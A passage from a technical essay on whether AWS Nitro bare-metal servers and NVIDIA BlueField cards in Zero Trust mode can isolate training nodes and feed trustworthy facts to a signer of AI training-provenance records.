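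The firmware check takes time. According to AWS's *Instances built on the Amazon Nitro System*, a bare-metal server can take 20 minutes to become available. That is about 0.05% of a 30-day training run, but it would be a nuisance for short experiments. The bare-metal types with GPUs on that page, g4dn.metal and g5g.metal, have small GPUs that few people would choose for training a large model.

Most of the evidence for Nitro's security comes from AWS itself. AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by NCC Group, a security consultancy, which affirmed AWS's security claims. The review covered the architecture, so it doesn't rule out mistakes in the implementation.

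In the Vercel research, the hosts were bare-metal servers that Vercel rented from AWS and divided into small virtual machines for its customers. An attacker who took over such a host would have had root on bare metal and could have read the data of every Vercel customer on it. The Nitro hardware would still have separated the attacker from AWS's control plane. Nothing in the Hacker News account suggests that Yibelo got past it.

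NVIDIA sells a card, BlueField, with which other providers can do something similar. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run it:

- In NIC mode the card acts as an ordinary network adapter, and the server's administrator can manage it.
- In DPU mode the card's own Arm processors control the network traffic, but the server's administrator can still update the card's firmware or change its mode.
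- In Zero Trust mode the server can no longer manage the card. The provider controls it through the Arm processors or a BMC, and root on the server cannot switch the mode back.

Zero Trust mode can stop the server from installing firmware on the card, taking ownership of its network port, or using its tracing and debugging features. Providers can set these restrictions individually with the tool described in NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, so a customer who knows only that the mode is on can't tell which restrictions apply. The restrictions protect only the card, so the provider still has to secure the motherboard and its BMC by other means.

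Zero Trust mode may not cover the network that matters most for training. NVIDIA's SuperNIC models, which it sells for traffic between GPUs, start in NIC mode by default, and Zero Trust does not work in that mode. A server could have one locked card for storage and management while root fully controls several ordinary adapters that carry GPU traffic. The switches would then have to keep tenants apart. On InfiniBand, a common type of high-speed network, DPU mode helps somewhat because the network's management tools run only on the card.

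### Using the card for signing

Such a card could probably host a signer. It is inside the training node's chassis, but the tenant's code doesn't run on it, and AWS already keeps encryption keys on its cards where customers' code can't read them. But the signer would have to accept requests only from the control plane, not from the node.

There seems to be little reason to put the signing key on the accelerator cards. A job on 125 nodes needs only one signed record, and it is simpler to have one external signer produce it. Copying the key to 125 cards would give attackers more places to look for it, and giving each card its own key would leave verifiers with 125 signatures to handle.

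The cards would be more useful for supplying facts to that signer. Depending on the design, a card could report whether the firmware passed its checks, which system image the server started from and when it restarted. It could also block remote logins during a release run and log every outside machine the node contacted. Root on the node could not erase that log. The card could not report what the GPUs computed or read encrypted traffic, so it would fill only part of the gap in the training record.

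Parts of such a system exist. AWS (2026) lists EC2 Instance Attestation, a 2025 feature that lets customers check that a rented machine is running trusted software. It also lists the Nitro Isolation Engine, introduced in 2026, which has a mathematical proof that it keeps virtual machines apart. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (2026) shows providers how to set up bare-metal servers in Zero Trust mode and collect health and performance data from services on the cards. None of these documents describes sending a card's reports to a provenance signer or running the signer on the card, and it is unclear whether any provider does either privately.
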